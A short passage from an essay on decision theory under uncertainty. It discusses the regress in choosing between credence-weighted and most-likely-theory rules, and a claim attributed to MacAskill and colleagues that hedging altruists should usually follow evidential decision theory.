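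A more basic difficulty is that weighting theories by credence is itself a theory about how to choose, and someone might doubt it. A rival rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely, so that an agent who favours CDT takes both boxes. An agent unsure between these two rules needs a third to decide between them, and could be unsure about that one too. MacAskill and colleagues assume that this regress has some solution, and claim only that if people should hedge, altruists should usually follow EDT.
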